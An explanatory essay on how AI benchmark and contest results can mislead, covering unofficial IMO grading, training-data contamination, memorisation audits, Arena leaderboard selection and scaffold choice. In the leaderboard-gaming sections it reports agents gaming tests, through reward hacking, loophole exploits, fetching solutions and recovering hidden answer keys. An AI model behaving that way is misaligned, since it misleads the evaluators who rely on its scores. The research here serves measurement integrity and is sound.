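OpenAI did not enter the IMO. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that the company tested its model on the published problems. According to the OpenAI researcher who announced the result, three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently and had to agree on the score. Former medallists know the standard, but these graders worked for the company making the claim and had not graded that year's students.

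This difference could have mattered, because 35 points was exactly the threshold for gold. If the official coordinators had deducted one point from OpenAI's proofs for a small gap, the score would have earned silver. A serious error is unlikely, because many mathematicians could read the published proofs, but whether to deduct a point is a matter of judgement.

The companies also disagreed about when to announce their results. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the IMO's board had asked AI companies to wait until experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. OpenAI published first, and one of its researchers replied that the company had spoken to the IMO beforehand. A company that waits for official grades risks getting less press coverage than one that grades its own work and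 announces sooner.

### The perfect scores of 2026

The July 2026 IMO in Shanghai had 666 contestants. Two Chinese companies claimed scores of 42 out of 42, Huawei for its system Celia and Xiaohongshu (the social media company also known as RedNote) for its model dots-note-3.0. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reported Xiaohongshu’s result as the first perfect score by an AI model.

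The public evidence that the organisers confirmed these scores is weak. Chen quotes no organiser. In The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*, Xiaohongshu says that the solutions went to the IMO's organisers for grading and that the rules prohibited human intervention. The article cites the official scoreboard only for the students, seven of whom had perfect scores. Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), a Romanian newspaper report, describes both AI results as officially graded, but the only statement it quotes on the grading also comes from Xiaohongshu. The two scores therefore rest on the companies' accounts of what the graders decided, though this is no reason to think the claims false. In 2025, by contrast, the IMO's president confirmed Google DeepMind's score by name.

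Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported four more perfect scores of 42 points from his test of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI. Jurnalul points out that agents based on Anthropic's Claude did the grading, and that much of the press treated all six results as equivalent. Models can miss errors when they grade proofs, and these graders were also scoring a model from the company that made Claude.

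| Result | Who graded the proofs | Who reported the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025: 35 points | IMO coordinators | The company, with a statement from the IMO's president |
| OpenAI, 2025: 35 points | Three former medallists | The company |
| Huawei and Xiaohongshu, 2026: 42 points each | IMO organisers, by the companies' account | The companies |
| Four other models, 2026: 42 points each | Agents based on Claude | The investor who ran the test |

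The 2026 entries were also not fully live, because the companies received the problems only after the students had finished, and then had their own time limit. This order protects the students' exam but weakens the guarantee against contamination. Jurnalul correctly argues that a model can't have seen the answers in training if the problems are secret until the contest begins. But people discuss olympiad problems online as soon as the exam ends, so a system with internet access could find solutions during its run. To judge this risk, readers would need to know whether the companies' systems had such access and how long after the exam they started.

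### Did the IMO teach anything?

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the two AI gold medals of 2025 showed little about progress because of the exam's mix of problems. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team. Chen rated the five problems that both systems solved at 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the sixth, which neither solved, at 50, a level he calls "brutal". An IMO usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems, so this exam was unusually lopsided.

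AI systems had already solved harder problems than the first five at the 2025 IMO. Two months earlier, Google had announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad. At the 2024 IMO, Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40. The sixth problem of 2025 was far harder than anything an AI system had solved. The 2025 contest therefore didn't test whether the new systems could solve problems rated between 30 and 45, the range of most interest.

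A simple calculation makes the argument more exact. If a forecaster gives a system probability $p$ of solving a problem, the average information in the result, measured in bits, is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The expected information from a problem's result is largest, at one bit, when the forecaster's probability $p$ that the system solves it is one half, and close to zero when the forecaster is almost sure of the result. As an invented example, suppose a well-informed forecaster in 2025 had given the systems a 95% chance on each of the first five problems and 2% on the sixth. If the results are independent, the exam would yield about 1.6 bits on average, compared with six bits if every problem had a 50% chance. Epoch AI concedes that someone who knew less about AI would have learned more from the same exam.

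Epoch AI also compared the proofs with how people solve these problems. The easiest problem for people is somewhat geometric, and the models wrote paragraphs of algebra where Chen's solution uses one sentence. The problem rated 25 can be solved by trying the obvious thing at each step, which is what the models did. Neither proof required an ability that earlier models lacked.

The systems' reliability did impress Epoch AI. The systems had one submission per problem and produced five proofs without a logical gap. No program could check these proofs for them, so they had to be good enough at judging when an argument was complete. That skill is useful far beyond mathematics, because much professional work has no automatic scorer.

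If the AI systems' perfect scores in 2026 are right, the systems solved even the hardest problems on that exam, so the gap between "medium" and "brutal" problems no longer limits what can be concluded. Perfect scores were about as rare among students in 2026 (seven out of 666) as in 2025 (five out of 630), which is weak evidence that the hardest problems were not unusually easy. The student scores don't show how hard any single problem was, because two fairly hard problems can make perfect scores as rare as one brutal problem does. A proper test of Epoch AI's argument would compare the difficulty rating of each 2026 problem with those of the hardest problems that systems had solved before July.

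But the exam, like METR's task suite, can't rank systems that reach its upper limit, and six reportedly got perfect scores. Jurnalul doesn't name any company that entered and scored lower, so readers can't work out how often AI systems now get everything right.

Confirming the official grades would strengthen Epoch AI's point about reliability, since six flawless proofs are harder to produce than five. But lenient grading is also most misleading for a perfect score, because all six proofs must be free of gaps and a careless grader can miss a subtle one.

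AtCoder's 2026 algorithm contest was more informative by the same reasoning. Minaiev had expected his system to solve every problem, but two were close to its limit, and the hours it spent on them show roughly where that limit was.

### How organisers are adapting

Some organisers now choose problems with AI in mind. The organisers of the International Conference on Functional Programming (ICFP)'s annual programming contest did not want entrants to win by running an unattended agent for the full 72 hours. Royalty (2026), in *I'm running a programming contest*, describes "littleman", the language that he and three friends invented for the contest. A littleman program is a two-dimensional drawing in which little men walk over instructions to carry them out and exchange data through pipes that the programmer draws.

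This is a sensible design for an enjoyable contest. No model could have trained on the language, because it had not been published, and the spatial layout targets a weakness in geometry that Epoch AI had noticed in the models. But the organisers also published a textbook on the language, which an agent can read as well as a person can. AtCoder tried to choose a problem that favoured people, and OpenAI's system still won.

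If organisers choose problems that current models do badly on, results also become harder to compare over time, because AI systems may stay at the same rank for years while improving a great deal. A poor result in such a contest is evidence about the weakness it was designed around. Neither that result nor a win in a contest that suits AI is evidence about programming in general.

Another option is to give AI systems their own competition, as the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence did in 2026 by creating a separate track. Under its rules (IOAI, 2026), the published ranking marks which entries the jury has verified, and only the olympiad may state how the systems compare with people. A model that the public can't use receives a percentile but no award. These rules address several of the problems at the IOI and the IMO, above all that companies could write their own comparisons.

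The arrangement still has weaknesses. According to IOAI's *AI Model Track*, an organisation may enter one model free, or two if it sponsors the olympiad, and pays 25,000 euros for each further model, so a rich company can buy more chances of a high rank. Participation is fully remote, and each organisation that enters may nominate a jury member, subject to the olympiad's approval. The track's report will give private models' percentiles but not their scores, so readers won't know whether a small difference in rank reflects a large difference in score.

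### What to ask of a contest claim

- Have the organisers confirmed the result in their own words, and does their statement cover the run or only the answers?
- Who could see the system while it worked, and what would have stopped an engineer from helping it?
- Did it receive the problems at the same moment as the people? If it received them later, did it have internet access?
- How many systems did this developer enter, in this contest and in earlier ones, and where are the results of the others?
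- What score does the system get when the developer runs it again on the same problems, and how much computing does each run use?
- Which problems were beyond earlier systems, and did this one solve any of them?
- What has the developer paid the organisers, and for what?

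## Past problems and contamination

The problems, scoring rules and human results of a live contest usually stay online afterwards, so researchers can easily place a model on a past leaderboard, often with thousands of human results for comparison. But companies that collect text for training can download the same pages. A model may have been trained on the problems, the winners' solutions and years of discussion about both, and to that extent its score measures memory, whereas the people who competed saw each problem for the first time.

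### How a model can meet a problem early

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA's report on two of its open models, describes how the company searched its later-stage training data for questions from 30 benchmarks. NVIDIA treats four kinds of overlap as contamination. To illustrate them, suppose a test question asks how many ways eight rooks can stand on a chessboard without attacking one another.

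- Copy: the training data contain the question itself, perhaps with minor edits.
- Paraphrase: the training data contain the same problem in other words or in another language.
- Answer leakage: a training problem asks for an eighth of the number of such arrangements, so anyone who solves it finds the test's answer on the way.
- Method leakage: a training problem asks about seven rooks on a seven-by-seven board, and the same argument solves both.

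An agent with internet access can also find the answer by searching during the test. Cleaning the training data does nothing to prevent this.

Whether method leakage is unfair depends on what a company claims about its model. Students prepare for contests by working through old problems, and nobody calls it cheating when they recognize an argument in the exam. Knowing the standard methods is likewise part of being able to solve standard exam problems, but a training set full of near-identical problems undermines a claim that the model finds new arguments. NVIDIA had a model rate the unfair advantage in each case from 0 to 4, and removed training texts that scored 3 or more.

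The search found matches for a quarter of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and none for eight other benchmarks, most of them recent. Some MATH-500 problems had been translated into Chinese and altered, for example to ask for the sum of the numerator and denominator of the original answer. These versions share almost no wording with the test questions, but a model trained on them can still learn the answers.

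### MLE-bench: 75 old competitions

People compete on the website Kaggle to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 past Kaggle competitions into *MLE-bench*, a test of machine-learning engineering. They started from 5,673 completed competitions, left out those organised by Kaggle's users, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They estimated that, not counting the time to train models, an experienced engineer would need under two hours to produce a sensible solution for 22 of the 75 competitions and over ten hours for 15.

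Kaggle often keeps a competition's test data secret even after the competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually 10% of it, and checked that an example submission scored about the same on both. This should keep agents' scores roughly comparable with people's on average. However, Kaggle had published those training examples with their answers, so the rebuilt test sets are more exposed to contamination than the originals.

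An agent receives the medal its score would have earned on the competition's final leaderboard. In a competition with 2,000 teams, the top 14 get gold, the next 86 silver and the next 100 bronze. In one with 50 teams, the top 20 get a medal. The main result is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal, so a success can mean placing in the top 10% of one competition but only the top 40% of another.

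In 2024, the best agent was OpenAI's o1-preview in AIDE, a scaffold built for Kaggle competitions. It won a medal in 16.9% of attempts, and in 34.1% of competitions when it had eight attempts at each. More than half of its medals were gold, although Kaggle's rules limit gold to at most a quarter of the medals in a competition. When the agent did well, it often beat nearly the whole field. Chan and colleagues point out that agents can use newer technology than the original competitors had, which may explain this. The rebuilt test sets may also have been easier in some competitions, or the agent may have known the winning approach.

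The team ran several checks for contamination, all on GPT-4o. One measured the model's familiarity with each competition as the average probability it gave to each successive token of the competition's main page and its five most popular discussion posts. Familiarity didn't correlate with performance. In another check, the team rewrote all 75 competition descriptions to hide where the tasks came from. GPT-4o won medals in 8.5% of attempts with the original descriptions and 8.4% with the rewritten ones.

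This second result is only partly reassuring. The standard errors are 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points, so the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.2 to 2.4 points, and recognising the competition could still account for over a quarter of the model's medals. An agent might also recognise a famous dataset from its columns, whatever the description says. Chan and colleagues don't guarantee that the result holds for later models, which may have been trained on more of Kaggle's pages.

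Agents and people also worked under very different conditions. An agent had 24 hours and one graphics chip, while people often had weeks or months. When GPT-4o was given 100 hours, its medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. People could typically submit up to five times a day and see a provisional score, whereas agents could only check that their file had a valid format. But people in an old competition couldn't use software that came out later. A medal on MLE-bench therefore doesn't show how an agent would do against people competing today with current tools.

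Scores have risen sharply since then. In March 2026, Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, a third-party registry, listed a top score of 77.78%, and 90.91% on the 22 easiest competitions. The top-scoring agent, Disarray, combines four models from three companies. The registry's figures need some care because MLE-bench results depend on how people run the benchmark. *Praxist* (2026), a paper on another agent, reports its own runs on all 75 competitions but does not compare them with the public leaderboard, where entries follow different conventions and average several runs.

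Other researchers have found faults in the benchmark itself. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) lists corrections to four tasks in which agents had received the wrong files. More seriously, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that an agent could recover the hidden answers in 74 of the 75 competitions. This doesn't mean Disarray or any other agent did so, but a medal rate near 80% needs evidence that the agent had no access to the answers.

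### Searching the training data

A developer can look for test problems in its own training data, usually by matching text. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the developers searched for any run of eight tokens that a training document shared with a benchmark question. They acknowledge that this misses paraphrases and translations.

To measure how much such methods miss, NVIDIA researchers altered every question in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in 13 ways that included cropping, paraphrasing and translating. They then tried to match the altered versions to the originals. Text matching found 26% of the matches, comparing meaning through numerical representations of each text found 61%, and a language model acting as judge found 87.5%. None of the three falsely flagged any of 731 questions from a similar benchmark. In practice the judge finds less, because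 it checks only the pairs that the other two methods select. A clean result from text matching alone is therefore weak evidence that a model was not trained on the problems.

To tell whether an agent looked up the answer during the test, evaluators need a record of its searches and page visits. Chan and colleagues had GPT-4o read each agent's log for attempts to use forbidden resources, and compared submitted code with 50 public solutions from the same competition. They found no violations. Such checks can miss an agent that reads a winner's strategy on an ordinary-looking page and then writes its own code. They also can't detect searches that a provider runs on its own servers and leaves out of the log. Cutting off internet access is more reliable, if the task can be done without it.

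### Getting the model to reveal what it remembers

Outsiders rarely have access to the training data, so they have to look for signs of memorisation in what a model writes. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a simple way to do this with base models, which have been trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, and let it keep writing after it had answered.

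Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered one problem from the programming benchmark HumanEval and then wrote out the next four, none of which was in the input, in order and with their reference solutions. It also reproduced a typing error, "examble". Over many such runs, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 80.1% of GSM8K word for word, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base were 9.1% and 0.8%.

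Recitation on this scale can't be due to chance, but a model that recites nothing may still have learned from the problems. A problem counted as leaked only if the model reproduced both the question and the reference answer. ERNIE reproduced both for just 6.1% of HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, probably because many of its reference solutions are written differently from HumanEval's.

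The researchers also recalculated each model's scores with every leaked problem marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, which moved it from first to last among the four models they tested. On HumanEval, its score fell from 100% to 3.66% because the researchers had flagged all but six problems as leaked. The model solved all six. On GSM8K, the published figures imply that it solved about 92% of the flagged problems and 86% of the others. Memorisation may therefore have added much less to its score than the adjustment removed. Or the model may have memorised the unflagged problems too, since most of the test set was evidently in its training data. Only a test on new problems could show which explanation is right.

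Agents can reveal hidden tests as well as answers. Schaeffer and Räuker found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from Moonshot AI, sometimes stated rules that appeared only in the hidden tests of Terminal-Bench. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the experiment on a newer version of the benchmark. The model stated such a rule while working on nine of 63 tasks, compared with one of 63 for its predecessor. When prompted to list its instructions, it included hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks.

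Some of these may be good guesses. One task asked for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and the model listed the note range that the hidden test would check for each voice. Music textbooks give typical ranges, so the model could have known them without seeing the test. The original study has stronger evidence. When Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict a hidden rule, the model still followed that rule.

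One common test for memorization asks a model which file in a program needs changing, without showing it the code. A correct answer is taken to mean that the model remembers the fix, but the test needs a control because the model could also have made a good guess. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) found that 31.7% of the benchmark's problem descriptions already named a correct file. The rate was 28.6% for comparable bug reports outside the benchmark, so bug reports commonly include this information. The researchers had to exclude these cases to avoid treating a file name the model had read in the description as evidence of memory.

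### When a harder test looks like contamination

Researchers can also compare a model's scores on old and new problems. GSM1k, created in 2024, is a set of new questions written in the style of GSM8K to check whether models did worse on them. A large drop suggested that a model had learned the old questions rather than how to solve that kind of problem in general.

A more recent benchmark, MaxxBench, alters the requirements or starting code of 89 existing programming tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* ran MaxxBench and found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the altered ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. This could mean that the models had trained on the originals, or that the changes made the tasks harder. Timing people on both versions would help distinguish between these explanations.

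An invented example shows how large the effect of difficulty can be. Suppose a model solves 48 of 60 problems from contests held before its training cutoff, the date of its newest training data, and 33 of 60 from later contests. Its success rate drops from 80% to 55%. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{60}+\frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{60}} \approx 0.082,$$

so the drop is 25 percentage points with a 95% interval of about 9 to 41. Chance is an unlikely explanation, and it would be tempting to report contamination.

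Now suppose that human contestants solved 62% of the older problems and 45% of the newer ones, a drop of 17 points. If the newer problems were also 17 points harder for the model, only 8 points of its drop remain unexplained, with an interval of about −8 to 24 points. The model's results are then compatible with no contamination.

The correction assumes that a problem which is harder for people is equally harder for the model, which was far from true in AtCoder's 2026 finals. An older model can be a better control if its training ended before both sets of contests. It can't have memorised either set, so if its score also falls by 25 points, difficulty is the likely cause. If the new problems are easier, they can instead hide the effect of memorising the old ones.

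*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) used human results from two mathematics contests to adjust for difficulty. It compared each model's scores in 2024 and 2025 with those of people who held the same rank in both years. On the AIME, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher in 2024 than the human results predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The differences were much smaller on HMMT, a less famous contest whose problems are less likely to be in training data.

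The AIME has 30 problems a year. For a model that solves 70% of them, the standard error of the difference between two years is about 12 percentage points, so a 15-point gap could easily be chance. Finding the gap in many models adds less evidence than it seems to, because they all answered the same 60 problems, and the 2024 set may have happened to suit AI systems. QwQ's 40-point gap is much harder to explain without contamination, and the contrast with HMMT is also evidence of contamination.

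### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: models had memorised some of the solutions, and many of the tests were faulty.

OpenAI selected the benchmark's 500 problems in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. For the audit, it had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test, for example, imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentioned, so correct code with a different function name would fail. In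 another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single bug, while the tests checked fixes for three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, and faulty tests are one cause of failure. The faults affect about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%. If nobody could solve those without inside knowledge and all the other problems were sound, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%. The audit also provides little evidence about tests that are too lenient, since it covered only problems that the model often failed. METR found that maintainers would reject some code that passed the tests, which suggests that lenient tests are a problem too.

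OpenAI used GPT-5 to test GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for memorisation. For each problem, GPT-5 received the description, the tests and the original human-written fix, and had 15 turns to elicit memorised details from the other model. One judge model rated the answers, another checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much, and people reviewed the strongest cases. All three models reproduced original fixes or exact details of problem descriptions for some of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix when given only the task's identifier, which is especially strong evidence of memorisation because the prompt contained no hints.

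OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 problems each model had memorised, so its results can't be used to correct any model's score. A model that recites a fix under persistent questioning may not use it when solving the problem normally, but the audit includes a case where one apparently did. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't ask for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the software it was fixing, had introduced this parameter around version 4.1.

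In this case, the two faults reinforce each other. A test that requires an unstated name fails a capable programmer who has never seen the original fix and passes a model that remembers it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve. These make up 6.2% of the benchmark, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%. Nobody knows how much of that rise came from memory, but on such problems a higher score may indicate more contamination.

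OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but scores on the benchmark's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI has since audited it too.

### Fresh problems

MathArena avoids old problems by testing models on mathematics contests within hours or days of each one. By late 2025, Balunovic and colleagues had evaluated more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions, for about $2,000 in model fees. Contest organisers already write and check the problems, so MathArena gets good ones at little cost.

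A recent contest date alone doesn't guarantee that a problem is original. An internet search found similar versions of eight problems from the 2025 AIME and one from HMMT. These were mostly easy problems and did not affect the overall results.

A contest's problems may be in the training data of any model released after it. GPT-5 led MathArena's table for 2025 with an average of 91.3% on four contests, all held months before its release. MathArena marks such results as a possible contamination risk, but people can easily omit that warning when they quote the score. Hard contests are also scarce. Balunovic and colleagues expected the best models to solve nearly everything in the contests with numerical answers as early as 2026, which would leave little to measure even if every problem were new.

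The small number of problems also makes the scores less certain. MathArena reports GPT-5's average as 91.3% plus or minus 2.4 points, but it calculates that margin as if four answers to each of 130 problems were 520 independent results. If answers to the same problem had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be about plus or minus 3.8 points.

### Private sets, and who holds them

A benchmark's owner can also keep the problems secret, but scores still reveal information about them. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024 and acknowledged the risk of overfitting. For example, if a developer submits 100 versions of a system that would each solve half of all such tasks in the long run, and their results are independent, the best version will score about 63%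 on those 100 tasks by luck alone. The developer can honestly report that score without having seen any of the tasks. Limiting the number of submissions reduces the problem, as does a final test on tasks for which nobody has received a score.

Keeping problems secret also gives power to whoever holds them. Balunovic and colleagues criticise FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of hard mathematics problems, because only some organisations got access to it, citing a post by Epoch AI about OpenAI and FrontierMath. They also object that outsiders can't verify results on a private benchmark.

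A developer that can see the problems, or score its models on them whenever it likes, can benefit without training on them, though such selective access doesn't prove that anyone's score is inflated. The developer can pick whichever version of a model does best, which Balunovic and colleagues also count as contamination, or collect more training material in the areas where the model fails. A promise not to train on the problems would not rule out either practice. A competitor without access can't do these things, so the two companies' scores would not be comparable even if both acted in good faith.

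The owner of a private set can reduce this advantage by withholding some problems from every developer, testing all models on those problems itself, and publishing the results separately. If a company's model scores much higher on problems the company has seen than on equally hard ones it hasn't, that access may have raised its score. The owner should also state who paid for the benchmark and who has seen which problems. Some exposure still remains, because testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers requires sending the questions there.

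### Testing before the problems are public

A prospective evaluation, such as NVIDIA's run during the 2026 informatics olympiad, protects best against contamination. Unpublished papers can serve the same purpose for research tasks. The developer should record the exact model and scaffold before the problems come out, so it can't change the system afterwards and present the result as the original run.

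This protection applies to one system on one occasion. A model released a month later needs new problems, which may be harder or easier, so the developer can't treat a difference in scores as progress without controlling for difficulty. The developer could do this by also running the earlier model on the new problems, if it still has that model and its scaffold.

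## Leaderboard gaming and exploited scorers

A score can overstate what a system can do even when nobody has seen the problems before. Developers may test many versions and publish only the best result, or tune a model to whatever a particular test rewards. Systems may also raise their scores without doing the intended task, which is called scorer exploitation or reward hacking. These problems need different remedies. Requiring developers to publish every result prevents them from hiding weak ones, but it doesn't prevent an agent from searching for the answer key.

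The leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, treats rule-breaking by submitters differently from exploits that a model finds by itself. If submitters alter the benchmark or give their agent information about specific tasks, the maintainers remove the whole entry, as they did with an agent that contained stored solutions. If a model exploits a loophole by itself, it scores zero on that trial. The distinction is less clear when the exploit comes from the scaffold, the software that runs the model. One agent began each task with a setup step that sometimes fetched a solution from the internet, and the maintainers rescored those trials to zero.

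### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now just Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, compares answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site turns these "battles" into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(s_B-s_A)/400}}$$

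A model with a 15-point lead should win about 52% of battles.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. It found that some companies tested many unreleased variants under anonymous names, then chose which one to release. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google had ten. The study found no private models from academic labs.

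Companies with more models in more battles also collect more of the public's prompts, which they can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (those anyone can download) together received 29.7%. To measure how much such data help, they trained versions of one model with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The paper's much-quoted "112%" gain is this increase relative to the starting rate.

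Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they say they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles.

### How much choosing the best variant adds

Suppose a company privately tests ten variants that are all equally good, with a true score of 1,200. Each measurement has a standard error of 10 points, which is about what 1,200 votes against evenly matched opponents would give. As with the best of ten people, the best of ten measurements is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected best score is

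$$1200 + 1.54 \times 10 \approx 1215.$$

The company can publish a score about 15 points above the true value by picking the variant whose score was raised most by random error, even though every vote was honest and every measurement was unbiased.

The site can remove this bias by setting the old votes aside and measuring the chosen variant again. The company chose the variant without seeing the new votes, so their error averages zero and the expected score is 1,200. Adding new votes to the old ones only reduces the bias. With equal numbers of each, about 8 of the 15 points remain.

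Real variants also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and each measurement has a standard error of $\sigma$, the best of ten will on average measure $1.54\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$ points above the mean variant. The share of this gain that is real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

When both are 10 points, the best variant scores 22 points above the average, but only 11 of those points are real. The other 11 are luck and would disappear on a fresh test.

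### The operators' reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputed the size of the effect, objecting that Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing with an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. The objection is fair, because the paper gives a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants in one place and about 100 points for ten in another, which would require standard deviations of about 27 and 65 points.

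LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, fading to zero as new votes arrive. The calculation above gives about 14 points if each variant gets 3,000 votes, so luck alone could plausibly explain LMArena's figure. A 50-point gain would have to come mostly from real differences. With a standard error of 10 points, about 43 of the 50 points would be real and 7 would be luck.

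LMArena concludes that private testing helps companies find their best model, "and that is a good thing". "Best" here means the variant that Arena's voters prefer, and a company that tests 20 variants has a large advantage over one that tests a single variant. LMArena replies that any provider may test as many variants as capacity allows, that its policy has been public since March 2024, and that it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere. But providers can't all make equal use of this policy, since a university group rarely has 20 finished variants to test.

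The two sides also disagree about an experiment in which Singh and colleagues secretly submitted the same model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. LMArena points out that the confidence intervals overlap, and the 17-point gap is well within what chance could produce. However, this doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that is allowed to publish the higher score benefits from such chance differences.

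LMArena objects that the 112% figure doesn't measure human votes, because ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard scores correlate closely with Arena scores. That correlation holds across models in general, but training on Arena-style prompts could weaken it. The experiment shows that training on such prompts helps models answer similar ones, but the gain in human votes remains unknown.

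### Llama 4 and the current rules

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, and a version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" appeared near the top of LMArena's leaderboard. It was not the version people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also published more than 2,000 head-to-head comparisons involving the model. According to The Decoder (2025), the model's answers were consistently longer, with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a provider that tested 27 private variants before one of its models entered the public ranking in second place.

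The version that Meta released came 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Luck in selection can't plausibly explain so large a drop. Only a test of the released model could reveal the problem, because new voters would probably have liked the experimental version's style too. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, who was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

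Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy, adopts some of the changes that Singh and colleagues recommended.

| Recommendation | Current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena shares private results only with the developer |
| Set a strict public limit on private variants | Developers may test several, within the system's capacity |
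| Remove proprietary and open models in equal proportion | No such rule |
| Choose models for battles by how uncertain their scores are | Public models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List every removed model | A public list records all models retired from battles |

The policy also deals with the main problem in the Llama 4 episode. A company that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the model it will release is identical to the one tested, and Arena removes the model if the two differ. Once Arena starts testing a public model, nobody can stop the test or withhold the score.

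If a model was tested anonymously before release, LMArena labels its score "preliminary" until it has enough fresh votes. In its 2025 reply, LMArena proposed a threshold of 2,000 fresh votes, but only for companies that tested more than ten models in parallel. The current rule applies however many models a company tested, but it sets no specific threshold and leaves unclear whether the votes that guided the company's choice of which model to release count after the label is removed. If they do, some of the selection bias remains. Developers also still receive conversation data from private tests, so the companies that test most learn the most about what voters ask.

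### One model, two scaffolds

A developer can also choose a scaffold after seeing the scores, and this can affect the score far more than choosing among variants. OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed over the right scaffold for ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argues that the standard scaffold understated its models' ability. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore had to work out each game again at every move. OpenAI reran the public games with its products' settings, which keep the reasoning and summarise long histories. The model's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI recommends that evaluators use these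 settings because customers do.

In September, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% with the standard scaffold and 99.9% with a second one. It interprets the scores as measuring different things. The standard scaffold gives every model the same minimal interface and leaves it to decide what to write down. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to work under those conditions. The second scaffold measures how well a model does with the context management its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both results and labels them.

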